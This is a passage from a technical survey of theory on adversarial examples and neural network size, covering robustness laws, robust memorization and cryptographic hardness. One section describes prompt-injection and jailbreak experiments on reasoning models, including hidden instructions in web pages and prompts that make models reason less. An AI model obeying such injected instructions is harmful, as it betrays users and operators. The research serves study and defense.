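Bubeck and Sellke applied their law to ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs with some 200,000 values each. They assumed an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of values per photograph. Under the law, a robust network would then need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while networks designed to be robust had 100 million to 1 billion at the time. Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because networks were too small.

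Bubeck and Sellke call this discussion highly speculative, and the ImageNet figure depends heavily on the assumed dimension. One study they cite puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40. With 14 million images, that gives 560 million parameters, a size networks had already reached. They warn that such estimates may not suit their theorem, since data confined to a smaller region behave as if they had a higher dimension. Still, whether size explains the networks' lack of robustness depends on which of two plausible dimensions is used.

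The comparison also mixes different quantities, because the law relates training error to the Lipschitz constant and the experiments measured accuracy on new images under attack. The law uses Euclidean distance, while the attacks limited the largest change to any pixel. Bubeck and Sellke expect a version of the law to hold for that measure as well, but did not prove one.

### Later versions of the law

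Much of the later work tests how far the assumptions can be relaxed. The limit on parameter size is essential for networks with three or more layers. Bubeck and Sellke built a three-layer network with a single adjustable parameter that can match at least three quarters of up to 2<sup>*d*</sup>/100 random labels, with a far smaller Lipschitz constant than the law would allow. The parameter can be as large as 2 to the power 2<sup>*d*</sup>, so writing it down takes about 2<sup>*d*</sup> bits, and the network still has to store the information despite having only one adjustable parameter.

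Husain and Balle (2021) proved the two-layer conjecture for networks with bounded weights in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*. They used Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random signs. If a class matches them poorly, any member that fits random labels must have a large Lipschitz constant. They also derived a lower bound for deeper networks, which shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, and took this to mean that depth makes robustness easier to achieve. But a weaker lower bound doesn't show that deep networks can reach it. With ten layers and a weight bound of 1, the number of examples *n* is divided by about a million inside the bound's square root, so for 60,000 examples the bound is too small to rule anything out.

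*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removed the limit on the weights for two-layer networks whose neurons compute piecewise-linear functions, such as ReLU. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for negative values and leaves positive values unchanged, so each neuron puts a crease in the network's output along a flat surface. At almost every point on a crease, no other crease cancels it, so if the network's Lipschitz constant is *L*, the slope can change by at most 2*L* there, however large the weights are. Shmalo could therefore cover the space of functions, instead of the space of weights, with a finite grid. The result matches the conjecture up to one logarithmic factor. Removing that factor and extending the full result to smooth neurons are still open problems.

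The assumption about the inputs matters more for real data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) allows any distribution of inputs within a bounded region. The lower bound then falls from √(*nd*/*p*) to √(*n*/*p*), which leaves open whether a network with about *n* parameters can fit the data smoothly. Wu, Huang and Zhang note that models with 10 million to 100 million parameters, far fewer than Bubeck and Sellke's estimate, can robustly fit ImageNet's training images. The two claims are compatible because fitting the training images robustly is easier than being robust on new ones.

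Wu and colleagues also proved a bound of about *n*<sup>1/*d*</sup> for models of any size. If a bounded region contains enough noisy examples, some with different labels must be close together, so any function that fits them must be steep. With *d* = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, *n*<sup>1/*d*</sup> is about 1.01, and with an effective dimension of 15 it is about 2. This effect hardly matters for images. It also isn't a case of incompressibility, because extra parameters can't remove it.

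*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) shows that the original law still holds for many distributions with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows, as long as the number of parameters, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most 61 times the number of examples. For MNIST, this limit is about 3.7 million, well below the 47 million parameters that the law requires for a Lipschitz constant of 1. For networks of that size, the guaranteed lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is smaller by a factor of order √*d*, or about 28. The paper also proves that some heavy-tailed data are easier to fit smoothly than the original law suggests, at least for extremely large networks.

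Peter's paper also gives explicit constants. For Gaussian data with the size and dimension of MNIST and a network with 1 million parameters, they reduce the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant from 7 to less than 0.01. On a sphere of radius 1, no two points are more than 2 apart, so any function that exactly fits labels of +1 and −1 has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1 anyway. The law therefore shows how the required size grows with *n* and *d*, but not whether a given network is too small.

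*The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves a version of the result for classifiers, in which a network with fewer than about *nd* parameters can fit its training data only by having a steep score function or low confidence in its predictions. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites work by Das and colleagues that extends the result from squared error to a broad family of loss functions, including common ones for classification.

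The extension most relevant to the conjecture is by Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), who studied networks with most of their connections removed. As Peter describes it, they count both the remaining parameters and the information that the choice of connections carries about the training data. This is close to measuring the network's description length.

None of these results shows that a network with enough parameters will be robust. Peter cites a study by Bombari and colleagues (2023) of random-feature models, which have a fixed random first layer and train only the last one. By the study's measure of sensitivity, these models never become robust, however many parameters they have. Another type of model in the study becomes robust at about *nd* parameters. Since some models above the threshold fail, size may not be the only reason a network below it fails.

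### Being right around every training example

A small Lipschitz constant is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. If the only training inputs are the numbers −1 and +1, which belong to different classes, a classifier that switches abruptly at 0 has an infinite Lipschitz constant, yet it still classifies both inputs correctly after any change smaller than 1. A network can also be steep only in regions that no adversary can reach. So even when the law of robustness implies that a network is steep somewhere, the network need not make a mistake near any training example.

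Robust memorization removes this problem by requiring the right label throughout a ball around each training input. The radius must be less than half the smallest distance between inputs with different labels, since otherwise balls with different labels could intersect.

*Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks* (Yu, Gao and Zhang, 2024) gives an explicit network that robustly memorizes any dataset at any permitted radius. Each pixel can change by at most the radius, so the "ball" around each image is a box. The labels are positive whole numbers. For each training image, the network computes a function that equals the image's label everywhere in its box. Outside the box, the function falls in proportion to how far each pixel's change exceeds the radius.

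Suppose that images with different labels differ by at least 0.5 in some pixel, and that the budget is 0.1. Then anywhere in the box around one image, that pixel differs from its value in a differently labelled image by at least 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, which exceeds the budget by at least 0.3. Yu and colleagues choose the rate of decline so that an excess of 0.3 brings the function to zero or below. The network outputs the largest value among these functions, which is always the right label inside a training image's box.

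The construction uses (*n* − 1)(12*d* + 5) + 2 non-zero parameters, or about 565 million for a dataset the size of MNIST. It is another lookup table, since it stores every training image in full. Some weights grow without limit as the budget approaches half the separation, so Yu and colleagues also give a two-class version that keeps the weights moderate and needs only about log *d* times as many parameters. Both networks are easy to build, but Yu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with two layers and a width of two can robustly memorize a given dataset.

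Smaller balls can take far fewer parameters. *The Cost of Robustness* measures the radius of the balls as a share of the largest possible one, a number between 0 and 1. For a share ρ above about 1/(5√*d*), it proves that about *nd*²ρ⁴ parameters are enough. For tiny ρ, about √*n* are enough, plus *d* to connect the inputs. It also proves lower bounds. This table applies its formulas to 60,000 points in 784 dimensions, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

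| Radius, as a share of the maximum | Parameters needed for some dataset | Parameters sufficient for every dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0000001 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| 0.007 | about 1,100 | about 27,000 |
| 0.1 | about 7,200 | about 3.7 million |
| 0.5 | about 155,000 | about 2.3 billion |

The construction in the second row allows errors on an arbitrarily small part of each ball. The counts include parameters set to zero, which is why the last figure is higher than the 565 million for Yu and colleagues' network. The counts are also based on Euclidean distance instead of the largest change to a pixel.

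The method behind the upper bounds explains why the radius matters. The network first projects the data onto fewer dimensions. This brings the centers of the balls closer together without shrinking the balls, so large balls soon overlap. If the balls are tiny, the network can project the data onto very few dimensions and then treat each ball almost like a single point. This agrees with *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (2025), which proves that a network can robustly memorize *n* points with a width that grows only with log *n*, although the permitted radius then depends on the width. But Yu and colleagues prove that some datasets require a width of at least *d* when the radius is close to the maximum.

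The first row of the table also shows the difference between parameters and bits. Only about 245 of the 1,000 parameters come from the √*n* term, which covers memorizing the labels. But if the labels are coin flips, the network must store about 60,000 bits, by the counting argument. That would take about 60 bits per parameter with 1,000 parameters, or about 245 bits per parameter with only 245.

In the last row, the bounds differ by a factor of about 15,000, so nobody knows how many parameters this kind of robustness requires in the worst case. The lower bound there also has little to do with incompressible data. Its proof uses a dataset with one point at the origin, labelled 2, and a point one unit along each coordinate axis, labelled 1. If the first layer has too few neurons, the network's output doesn't change along some directions. One of the points labelled 1 is then so close to such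 a direction that some input in its ball gets the same output as an input in the ball around the origin, even though the two balls need different labels.

The correct label in this dataset is 2 if the input is close to the origin and 1 otherwise, which is a very short rule. The required first layer can have a short description too. For example, it could copy each of the 784 coordinates to its own neuron. Its weight matrix would have 614,656 entries, but a one-line program could print them. So a robust network may need many parameters even when it needs to store little information. A proof of the incompressibility conjecture would have to rule out such regular networks, which a lower bound on the number of parameters doesn't do.

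Robust memorization is also limited as an explanation of adversarial examples because it covers only the training set. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that the best training methods already reach nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The same networks do much worse under attack on new images. They evidently have enough parameters to classify slightly altered training images correctly, so a shortage of parameters for robust memorization can't explain why they fail on new ones.

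### Being right around new inputs

Li and colleagues studied how large a network must be to stay robust on new inputs from the training distribution. They found that some tasks require a number of parameters exponential in the input dimension *d*, even though the two classes are well separated and a linear rule classifies every unperturbed input correctly.

In these tasks, the first *d* − 1 coordinates of an input give its position on a grid, with *K* possible values for each coordinate. The last coordinate is slightly above ½ for one class and slightly below ½ for the other. As in Nakkiran's task, a single number reveals the class until an adversary erases it, here by setting the last coordinate to exactly ½. The classifier must then determine the class from the grid position, and the *K*<sup>*d*−1</sup> positions can be assigned to classes in any way.

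To turn this into a bound on parameters, Li and colleagues use the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane, for example, can separate three points (not all in a row) in every possible way, but can't do so for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. For ReLU networks with *P* parameters and a fixed architecture, the VC dimension is at most about *P*². In outline, the argument is:

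1. Suppose that for every possible table, some network with *M* parameters is right throughout the budget.
2. One larger architecture, with about *M*³ parameters, can imitate all of these networks.
3. That architecture can label the *K*<sup>*d*−1</sup> points where the last coordinate is ½ in every possible way, so its VC dimension is at least *K*<sup>*d*−1</sup>.
4. Its VC dimension is also at most about (*M*³)² = *M*⁶. Therefore *M* must be at least about *K*<sup>(*d*−1)/6</sup>.

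Li and colleagues show that allowing the networks a few mistakes changes the bound only by a constant factor. If each network may be wrong on up to 10% of the inputs, the VC dimension must still be at least 5% of the size of the table.

With *K* = 10 and *d* = 31, the table has 10<sup>30</sup> entries, and the theorem requires about 100,000 parameters, ignoring constants. With *d* = 784, it requires more than 10<sup>130</sup> parameters. If each parameter has a fixed number of bits, the plain counting bound is much stronger. For *d* = 31 and 10% errors, almost every table needs about 5 × 10<sup>29</sup> bits. The VC argument, however, also covers parameters with unlimited precision.

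This theorem fits the conjecture best of the results in this section, because the incompressible part is the correct answer rather than noise in the training labels, and the resulting mistakes lie close to ordinary inputs. Li and colleagues describe their proof as a formal version of the common belief that robustness requires a more complicated boundary between classes. They also conjecture that the low robust accuracy of real networks comes from a limit on what the networks can express, rather than from poor training algorithms.

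The theorem doesn't establish this for real tasks, because it only proves that some tables are hard. An earlier result in the same paper is a good reason for caution. Li and colleagues first proved that if the only structure in the data is that the classes are well separated, some tasks require exponentially large networks even without an adversary. Yet real networks of ordinary size do very well on unattacked images, so Li and colleagues conclude that real data have helpful structure that this first theorem doesn't account for.

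The main theorem adds only one kind of structure, a linear rule for ordinary inputs. Once the adversary removes the easy clue that this rule relies on, the answers can still be completely random. Photographs don't seem to work like this, since people can still recognize a panda in an attacked photograph. The theorem doesn't show whether a network of practical size could do the same.

Real images also have fewer independent ways to vary than they have pixels, so Li and colleagues considered data on a smooth surface, or manifold, with *k* dimensions, where *k* is much smaller than *d*. They proved that a network can be robust on such a surface if its size is exponential in *k*, up to a factor of about log *d* in the exponent. Some tasks also require a size exponential in *k*.

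An exponential bound can still be small when *k* is small. Li and colleagues cite work that reduced MNIST images to about 10 dimensions. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and images of different classes always differ by at least 0.1 in some pixel, their lower bound for *k* = 10 and *d* = 784 is about 2 parameters, ignoring constants. If the minimum difference is 0.02 instead, the bound is about 5,700. Ordinary digit-recognition networks are already larger, so at this dimension the theorem gives no reason to think they are too small.

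## Can computation get round an information-theoretic limit?

Computation can sometimes get round the limit, because if a short program produces all the right answers, a small network can run the program instead of storing the answers. The counting bound still holds for almost every table of answers, but a table that such a program can produce is an exception. Limits on computation can make robustness harder to achieve, because a short program may take too long to run, or training may have no practical way to find it. These limits also restrict the adversary, who may be unable to find a mistake that certainly exists.

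### Tables that only look random

A table is pseudorandom if a short program produces it but no efficient test can distinguish it from coin flips. One practical way to make such a table is with a cipher such as AES-256, which scrambles a 128-bit block using a secret 256-bit key. Suppose we pick a key at random, give each question a 128-bit number, and define the right answer as the first bit of that number's encryption. The 256-bit seed (the key) and the public description of the cipher then determine about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> yes-or-no answers.

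A network can carry out the encryption exactly. AES consists of simple operations on bits, and a few ReLU neurons can perform each one. For two bits *a* and *b*, for example, a neuron that computes ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) outputs 1 only if both are 1. The wiring doesn't depend on the key, so the only parameters left to set are the key's 256 bits. By the counting bound, a network with so few adjustable bits gets close to half the answers wrong for almost every table of this size. But for any of the 2<sup>256</sup> tables that the cipher can produce, the network makes no errors when it has the right key.

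The same escape is possible in Nakkiran's task, where an adversary erases the number that reveals the answer and the classifier has to work out *g*(*z*) from a string of bits *z*. No small network can do this if *g* is a table of coin flips, but if *g* comes from the cipher, a small network that contains the key can. It can also undo small changes to *z* by rounding each value back to 0 or 1. Without the key, no practical test could distinguish the two tasks.

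Nobody has proved that AES or any other cipher produces pseudorandom tables. A proof that even one efficient generator is pseudorandom would also prove that P ≠ NP, which is a major open problem in computer science. Cryptographers trust ciphers because many people have tried to break them and failed.

### Five explanations

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn discuss the evidence for each of their four explanations in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*:

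1. No robust classifier exists. Geometric results support this for some distributions, but people classify photographs robustly and make few mistakes.
2. Finding one takes too much data. Schmidt and colleagues described a task in *d* dimensions where one example is enough for ordinary learning but robust learning takes at least about √*d*. For *d* = 3,072, that is only about 55, ignoring constants.
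3. Finding one takes too much computation.
4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

A few months later, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) added a case missing from the list. A robust classifier may exist, and we may even know what it is, but it may take too long to run.

In their example, a classifier has to distinguish random strings from the outputs of a pseudorandom generator. Suppose the generator stretches a 256-bit seed into 512 bits. It has at most 2<sup>256</sup> possible outputs among the 2<sup>512</sup> strings of that length, so fewer than one random string in 800,000 is within 50 bit flips of any output. A classifier could therefore label a string "generated" if it is within 25 flips of some output and "random" otherwise. For almost every input, this rule stays right whichever 25 bits an adversary flips.

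The rule takes one sentence to state, but the obvious way to apply it is to try all 2<sup>256</sup> seeds. If the generator is secure, no efficient classifier does noticeably better than guessing, even without an adversary. A task can therefore be too hard for any practical network even though its rule is highly compressible, because description length doesn't measure running time.

### A short rule that training can't find

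To support the third explanation, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn built a task around *k* hidden directions in *d*-dimensional space. In every other direction, the inputs follow a normal distribution whatever their class. In each hidden direction, one class clusters near certain values and the other near values in between. The positions and weights of the clusters give both classes the same mean, variance and higher moments as a normal distribution, up to some chosen order.

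Anyone who knows the hidden directions can classify an input by checking which clusters it falls near. Small changes to the input can't move it from most of one class's clusters to the other's, so this rule is robust. It is also short, since roughly *d* bits are enough to identify the right set of directions in the family used in the proof.

Relatively few examples are enough to identify the rule. Suppose there are 2<sup>1000</sup> candidate rules, one of which is always right within the budget. A candidate that fails on more than 10% of inputs under attack has at most a 0.9<sup>*n*</sup> chance of surviving *n* examples. By a union bound, about 6,650 examples leave less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that any such candidate survives. But checking 2<sup>1000</sup> candidates is impossible in practice.

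The paper proves that statistical-query algorithms, a large group of faster methods, also fail. Such an algorithm chooses a function and receives its average over each class, with a small error, without seeing individual examples. Gradient descent fits this description fairly well, because it adjusts a network using average gradients.

In this task, nearly every such average is almost the same as for a plain normal distribution. A query is useful only if it lines up with the hidden directions, and the family contains exponentially many nearly perpendicular possibilities for those directions. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn prove that robust learning takes a number of queries exponential in a power of *d*, even when the errors in the averages are exponentially small.

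They then add one coordinate that reveals the class, so a linear rule can classify ordinary inputs perfectly, but an adversary can erase that coordinate. Nakkiran's later task uses the same kind of coordinate.

The theorem requires no hardness assumption, but it applies only to statistical-query algorithms. It does not cover methods that compare individual examples, such as nearest-neighbor classification, although the paper gives reasons to expect that they would fail too. The known robust rule also tolerates only small changes, just under √(log *d*) in size, while a typical input has length about √*d*. For *d* = 3,072, these are about 3 and 55, ignoring constants.

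A short robust rule exists for this task, so if a network failed at it, incompressibility would not be the reason. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn say the most important open question is whether anything similar holds for natural data. They add that this question is hard even to state, because nobody agrees on what a natural distribution of images is.

### Cryptographic versions

Cryptography can extend the result from statistical-query algorithms to all efficient ones, under an unproved assumption. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues used a pseudorandom generator with a trapdoor, a piece of secret information that makes its output easy to recognize. Their generator uses the product of two large primes, and the trapdoor is the primes themselves. A classifier with the primes built in can do the task, but no efficient algorithm can learn to do it from examples if the quadratic residuosity assumption is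 true. Roughly, the assumption is that nobody can efficiently tell which numbers are squares modulo the product without knowing the primes.

Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, found a gap in this construction. The primes let a classifier directly recognize only exact outputs of the generator. To recognize an output that an adversary has altered, the classifier has to try undoing every possible set of bit flips. For a 512-bit string, this takes about 22 million attempts for up to 3 flips and more than 10<sup>42</sup> for up to 25. The primes therefore give an efficient classifier only for a small, fixed number of flips.

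Degwekar and colleagues avoided the problem with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that a decoder can recover it after some bits have changed. Their task works as follows:

1. Pick a secret key *k* for a pseudorandom function *F<sub>k</sub>*, which works like the cipher table above.
2. For each input, pick a random string *x*. Attach the bit *F<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) if the input belongs to one class and the opposite bit if it belongs to the other.
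3. Encode the result with the error-correcting code.
4. Put one more bit in front that reveals the class.

A classifier that reads only the front bit is always right on ordinary inputs. Once an adversary erases that bit, a classifier has to compute *F<sub>k</sub>*(*x*). A classifier that has the key can decode the string and check the attached bit, even if the adversary has flipped up to an eighth of the bits. No efficient learner can do noticeably better than guessing without the key, because that would require predicting the pseudorandom function.

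Each training example rules out about half of the remaining keys, so a few hundred examples would normally identify a 256-bit key. The difficulty is purely computational. A small, fast, robust network exists, and the data contain enough information to identify it, but no efficient algorithm can find it.

This theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nearly all cryptography depends on them. If a table of coin flips replaces *F<sub>k</sub>*, no efficient robust classifier exists at all, and the theorem holds without any assumption. This version strengthens Nakkiran's coin-flip task because an inefficient classifier can still be right after the adversary changes a constant fraction of the input.

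Degwekar and colleagues also describe a task they consider more natural. One class consists of the codewords of a random linear code, which are the strings that satisfy a certain set of parity checks. The other consists of the same codewords with every bit flipped. Without an adversary, a learner can use linear algebra to work out the code from examples, and can even generate new examples of both classes.

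An adversary who flips random bits turns this problem into a version of learning parity with noise (LPN), which cryptographers believe is hard. If the adversary flips, for example, 10 bits in a string of 10,000, a trapdoor allows efficient robust classification, but no efficient learner can find a classifier that works. If the adversary flips 1,000 bits, there is probably no useful trapdoor, though proving that no efficient robust classifier exists requires a stronger form of the LPN assumption. A similar construction uses learning with errors (LWE), a related problem with larger numbers in place of bits.

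Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse. If an efficient robust classifier exists for a task but no efficient algorithm can learn one, then the task can be used to build one-way functions. Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if recognizing images led to new cryptography, so they suggest that a practical learning algorithm probably exists for natural tasks that have an efficient robust classifier.

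This is a reason to doubt that the third explanation applies to photographs, but the converse uses a demanding definition of "hard to learn", in which a single efficient adversary must defeat every efficiently learned classifier. The definition also counts any polynomial running time as efficient. For a picture with 3,072 values, an algorithm that takes *d*<sup>10</sup> steps would need about 7 × 10<sup>34</sup> of them. Robust learning could be that slow without yielding a new cipher.

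### Simple rules and robust rules

In the tasks above, the robust rule takes too long to run or to find. Nakkiran also shows how restricting a classifier to simple rules can create a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, even when a robust rule is easy to run. In the task where each coordinate equals the right answer with probability 0.51, suppose a classifier adds up the first few coordinates and checks the sign. An adversary may shift each coordinate by 0.5.

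| Coordinates added | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51% | 51% |
| 3 | about 51.5% | about 13% |
| 101 | about 58% | less than 0.0001% |
| 10,001 | about 98% | practically zero |

Using more coordinates makes the classifier more accurate but gives the adversary more to change. Nakkiran proves such a trade-off for every rule that sums a subset of the coordinates. Rounding the coordinates first removes the trade-off. Nakkiran's theorem and the one about the coin-flip table are both unconditional.

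Real networks also tend to favor simple functions, which is known as simplicity bias. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) varied the strength of this bias in image classifiers. Weakening it usually made them more robust to attacks that use gradients. A stronger bias could help against Pixle, an attack that uses the classifier's output scores instead of gradients. The pattern fits Nakkiran's hypothesis, but a classifier that learns more complex functions may differ in other ways too.

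*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) gives a clearer example, using artificial data in which the best rule is known. Some coordinates separate the classes with five alternating bands, and others with a more complex pattern of seven. With a small perturbation budget, adversarially trained networks became robust by using only the simpler coordinates. Scrambling these coordinates reduced accuracy to 50%, and scrambling the others had no effect.

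With a larger budget, a perfectly robust classifier had to use both kinds of coordinate. Such a classifier existed, but adversarial training produced networks that did no better than guessing. This failure resembles the fourth explanation more than the conjecture, since a different training method might have succeeded.

### Adversaries with limited time

The last step of the incompressibility conjecture is that an adversary can find the network's mistakes. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, built tasks where this step fails. In these tasks, adversarial examples exist close to ordinary inputs, but finding them would require breaking a digital signature scheme.

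A digital signature is a short string that authenticates a message. Creating one requires a private key, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The construction starts with any classifier that has adversarial examples and attaches a signature to every input. The new classifier checks the signature first. If the check fails, it reports tampering instead of giving a label, which doesn't count as a successful attack.

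Suppose each signature has 512 bits and the adversary may change 10,000 bits of the input. An adversary with unlimited time can alter the picture to fool the original classifier, then try possible signatures until one matches the new picture. Together, these changes can easily fit within the 10,000-bit limit. An adversary with limited time can alter the picture in the same way but can't find a matching signature.

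The classifier also needs the public key, but the learner couldn't get a fixed key from ordinary examples. Garg and colleagues therefore create a new pair of keys for each input and attach the public one. The adversary could then replace the attached key with one whose private key they know. To prevent this, an error-correcting code spreads the public key over so many bits that the adversary can't replace it within the budget.

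A second construction works for classifiers that must always give a label, such as those that read traffic signs for a car. It repeats the signature many times, so the adversary can't destroy every copy. An efficient adversary almost never fools this classifier, while an unlimited one makes it wrong about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

These theorems assume that one-way functions exist, and the short signatures in the first construction require one-way functions that take exponential time to invert. Garg and colleagues also prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary. If efficient adversaries do worse than computationally unlimited ones on a task whose inputs are easy to generate, then some problems in NP must be hard on typical instances as well as in the worst case.

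By contrast, *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) proves that an efficient attack always exists for some distributions. The theorem covers inputs whose coordinates are independent and an adversary who may change a few coordinates by any amount. If the classifier is already wrong on a constant share of inputs, such as 1%, the attack turns almost any input into one the classifier gets wrong. It changes about √*n* of the *n* coordinates, which is about 55 for *n* = 3,072, ignoring constants.

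Partway through an input, the adversary can fill in the remaining coordinates at random many times to estimate how often the classifier will err given the choices so far. It changes a coordinate when doing so raises this estimate enough. The theorem is unconditional, and the attack needs no access to the classifier's parameters, only the ability to query it, check the right answers and draw new inputs.

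The two papers don't contradict each other, because a signature depends on the rest of the input, so its bits are not independent of the others. Photographs don't meet the assumptions of either theorem, because neighboring pixels are strongly related, which rules out the general attack, and nothing in an ordinary photograph works like a signature. Computational hardness might protect some future system designed around it, but it does little to protect today's image classifiers, since gradient attacks work so well on them.

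### Do the hardness assumptions still stand?

AI systems found several new attacks on cryptography in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on versions of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Neither affected systems in use. The cipher example above therefore still works with full AES-256. Weakening one signature scheme also doesn't affect the theorems of Garg and colleagues, which can use any secure scheme with short enough signatures.

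On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards chosen by NIST, and that both companies would move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. The main NIST standard for exchanging keys relies on a variant of LWE.

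| Assumption | Results that need it | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | The statistical-query bound, Nakkiran's theorems, the coin-flip task of Degwekar and colleagues, and the attacks of Mahloujifar and Mahmoody | Proved |
| One-way functions exist | The secret-key task of Degwekar and colleagues and the signature tasks of Garg and colleagues | Unproved, but widely believed |
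| LPN or LWE is hard | The tasks based on random codes | No efficient general attack known |
| Quadratic residuosity is hard | The trapdoor task of Bubeck and colleagues | No efficient attack published, but a large quantum computer would break it; nobody has said whether the December findings affect it |

If the last assumption failed, robust learning could still be computationally hard, because the secret-key task supports that conclusion under a weaker assumption. In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green's view that AI attacks should increase confidence in the problems that survive them. Green allowed for two exceptions, that AI might break all the hard problems or that we might live in "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world with one-way functions but no public-key cryptography. The tasks that need only one-way functions would still work in Minicrypt, but the trapdoor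 versions based on LPN and LWE would not.

If one-way functions did not exist, most cryptography would fail, but robust learning would become easier. The converse that Degwekar and colleagues proved implies that no task could then have an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn in their sense.

### More computation for each input

A defender can also spend more computation on each input. Reasoning models do this by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, reusing the same parameters at each step. The extra steps add no stored information, so they can't get round the counting bound on a random table. They could help if the right rule is short but takes many steps to apply, as with a cipher.

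Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They varied how much the models reasoned and how much effort the attacker made. They did no adversarial training for these tasks and gave the models no information about the attacks.

In one set of tests, each prompt contained a mathematics problem and a marked passage that the model was supposed to ignore. The attacker controlled the passage and tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the right answer, or multiply it by 7. One method filled the passage with many worked examples of the wrong behavior. Longer passages succeeded more often, but at any given length, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer.

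The decline wasn't always steady. When the attacker's goal was to make the model multiply the answer by 7, a little more reasoning at first made the attack more successful. Zaremba and colleagues think this was because the model couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions with very little reasoning.

In another test, the attacker inserted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED" into a web page that the model used to answer questions. More reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most settings. It also helped with images that other researchers had altered by up to 16 brightness levels out of 255. The image result is weaker evidence, because those researchers had designed the changes to fool Google's Bard, and an attack designed for the OpenAI model might have worked better.

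Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers reused successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. More reasoning made these attacks about twice as hard but did not prevent them.

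More reasoning didn't help in several cases:

- **Unclear rules.** An automated attacker reworded harmful requests until answering them no longer clearly broke the rules. It succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.
- **Direct control of the model's inputs.** Some attacks used gradients to optimize the numerical vectors that represent the text inside the model. With enough unrestricted vectors, these attacks succeeded nearly every time. Ordinary users can't do this.
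- **Too little reasoning.** Some prompts persuaded the model to reason less, which made other attacks easier. This worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.
- **Unproductive reasoning.** At all but the lowest level, the 5% of cases with the most reasoning had a higher attack success rate than typical cases. The model sometimes got stuck in long, useless chains of thought.

Reasoning worked best when the correct rule was short and the model already had it, as with "ignore the marked passage and multiply these numbers". The experiments therefore support the idea that some failures come from too little computation on each input. They don't test what happens when the correct rule is too long for the network. Even the failures on unclear rules don't test this, because people also disagreed about the right answers.

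Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that more reasoning also made smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, more robust. But when attackers could access the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. This is likely because a longer chain of thought gives the model more chances to write something it shouldn't, even if its final answer is safe.

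*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation helps most when the model is already fairly robust, or when the attacked inputs resemble its training data. Differences in model size didn't explain the results. The paper recommends training on attacked data first, even briefly, so that later reasoning has more effect. This suggests that extra computation mostly helps a model apply what it has already learned, and can't make up for a robust rule missing from its parameters.

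## Does high-dimensional geometry already guarantee adversarial examples?

High-dimensional geometry guarantees adversarial examples for some kinds of data. If the inputs cover a high-dimensional sphere evenly, any classifier that gets 1% of them wrong has an error close to almost every input. This would supply step 4 of the incompressibility conjecture, which infers from the existence of errors that some lie near ordinary inputs. But the guarantee applies to classifiers of every size, so it isn't evidence that a lack of capacity caused the errors. Photographs also don't seem to meet its conditions.

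### Concentration of measure

On a globe, a region around the North Pole can cover 1% of the surface and still be more than 8,000 kilometres from half of all places. This is impossible on a high-dimensional sphere, where concentration of measure puts almost every point close to any region of that size. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) gives the usual definition:

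$$\alpha(\varepsilon)=\sup\{\,1-\mu(A_\varepsilon) : \mu(A)\ge \tfrac12\,\}$$

Here μ(*A*) is the share of the space that a set *A* covers, and *A*<sub>ε</sub> contains every point within distance ε of *A*. So α(ε) is the largest share of the space that can be farther than ε from a set covering at least half of it. On a sphere of radius 1 in *n* dimensions, α(ε) is at most about 0.63*e*<sup>−(*n*−1)ε²/2</sup>.

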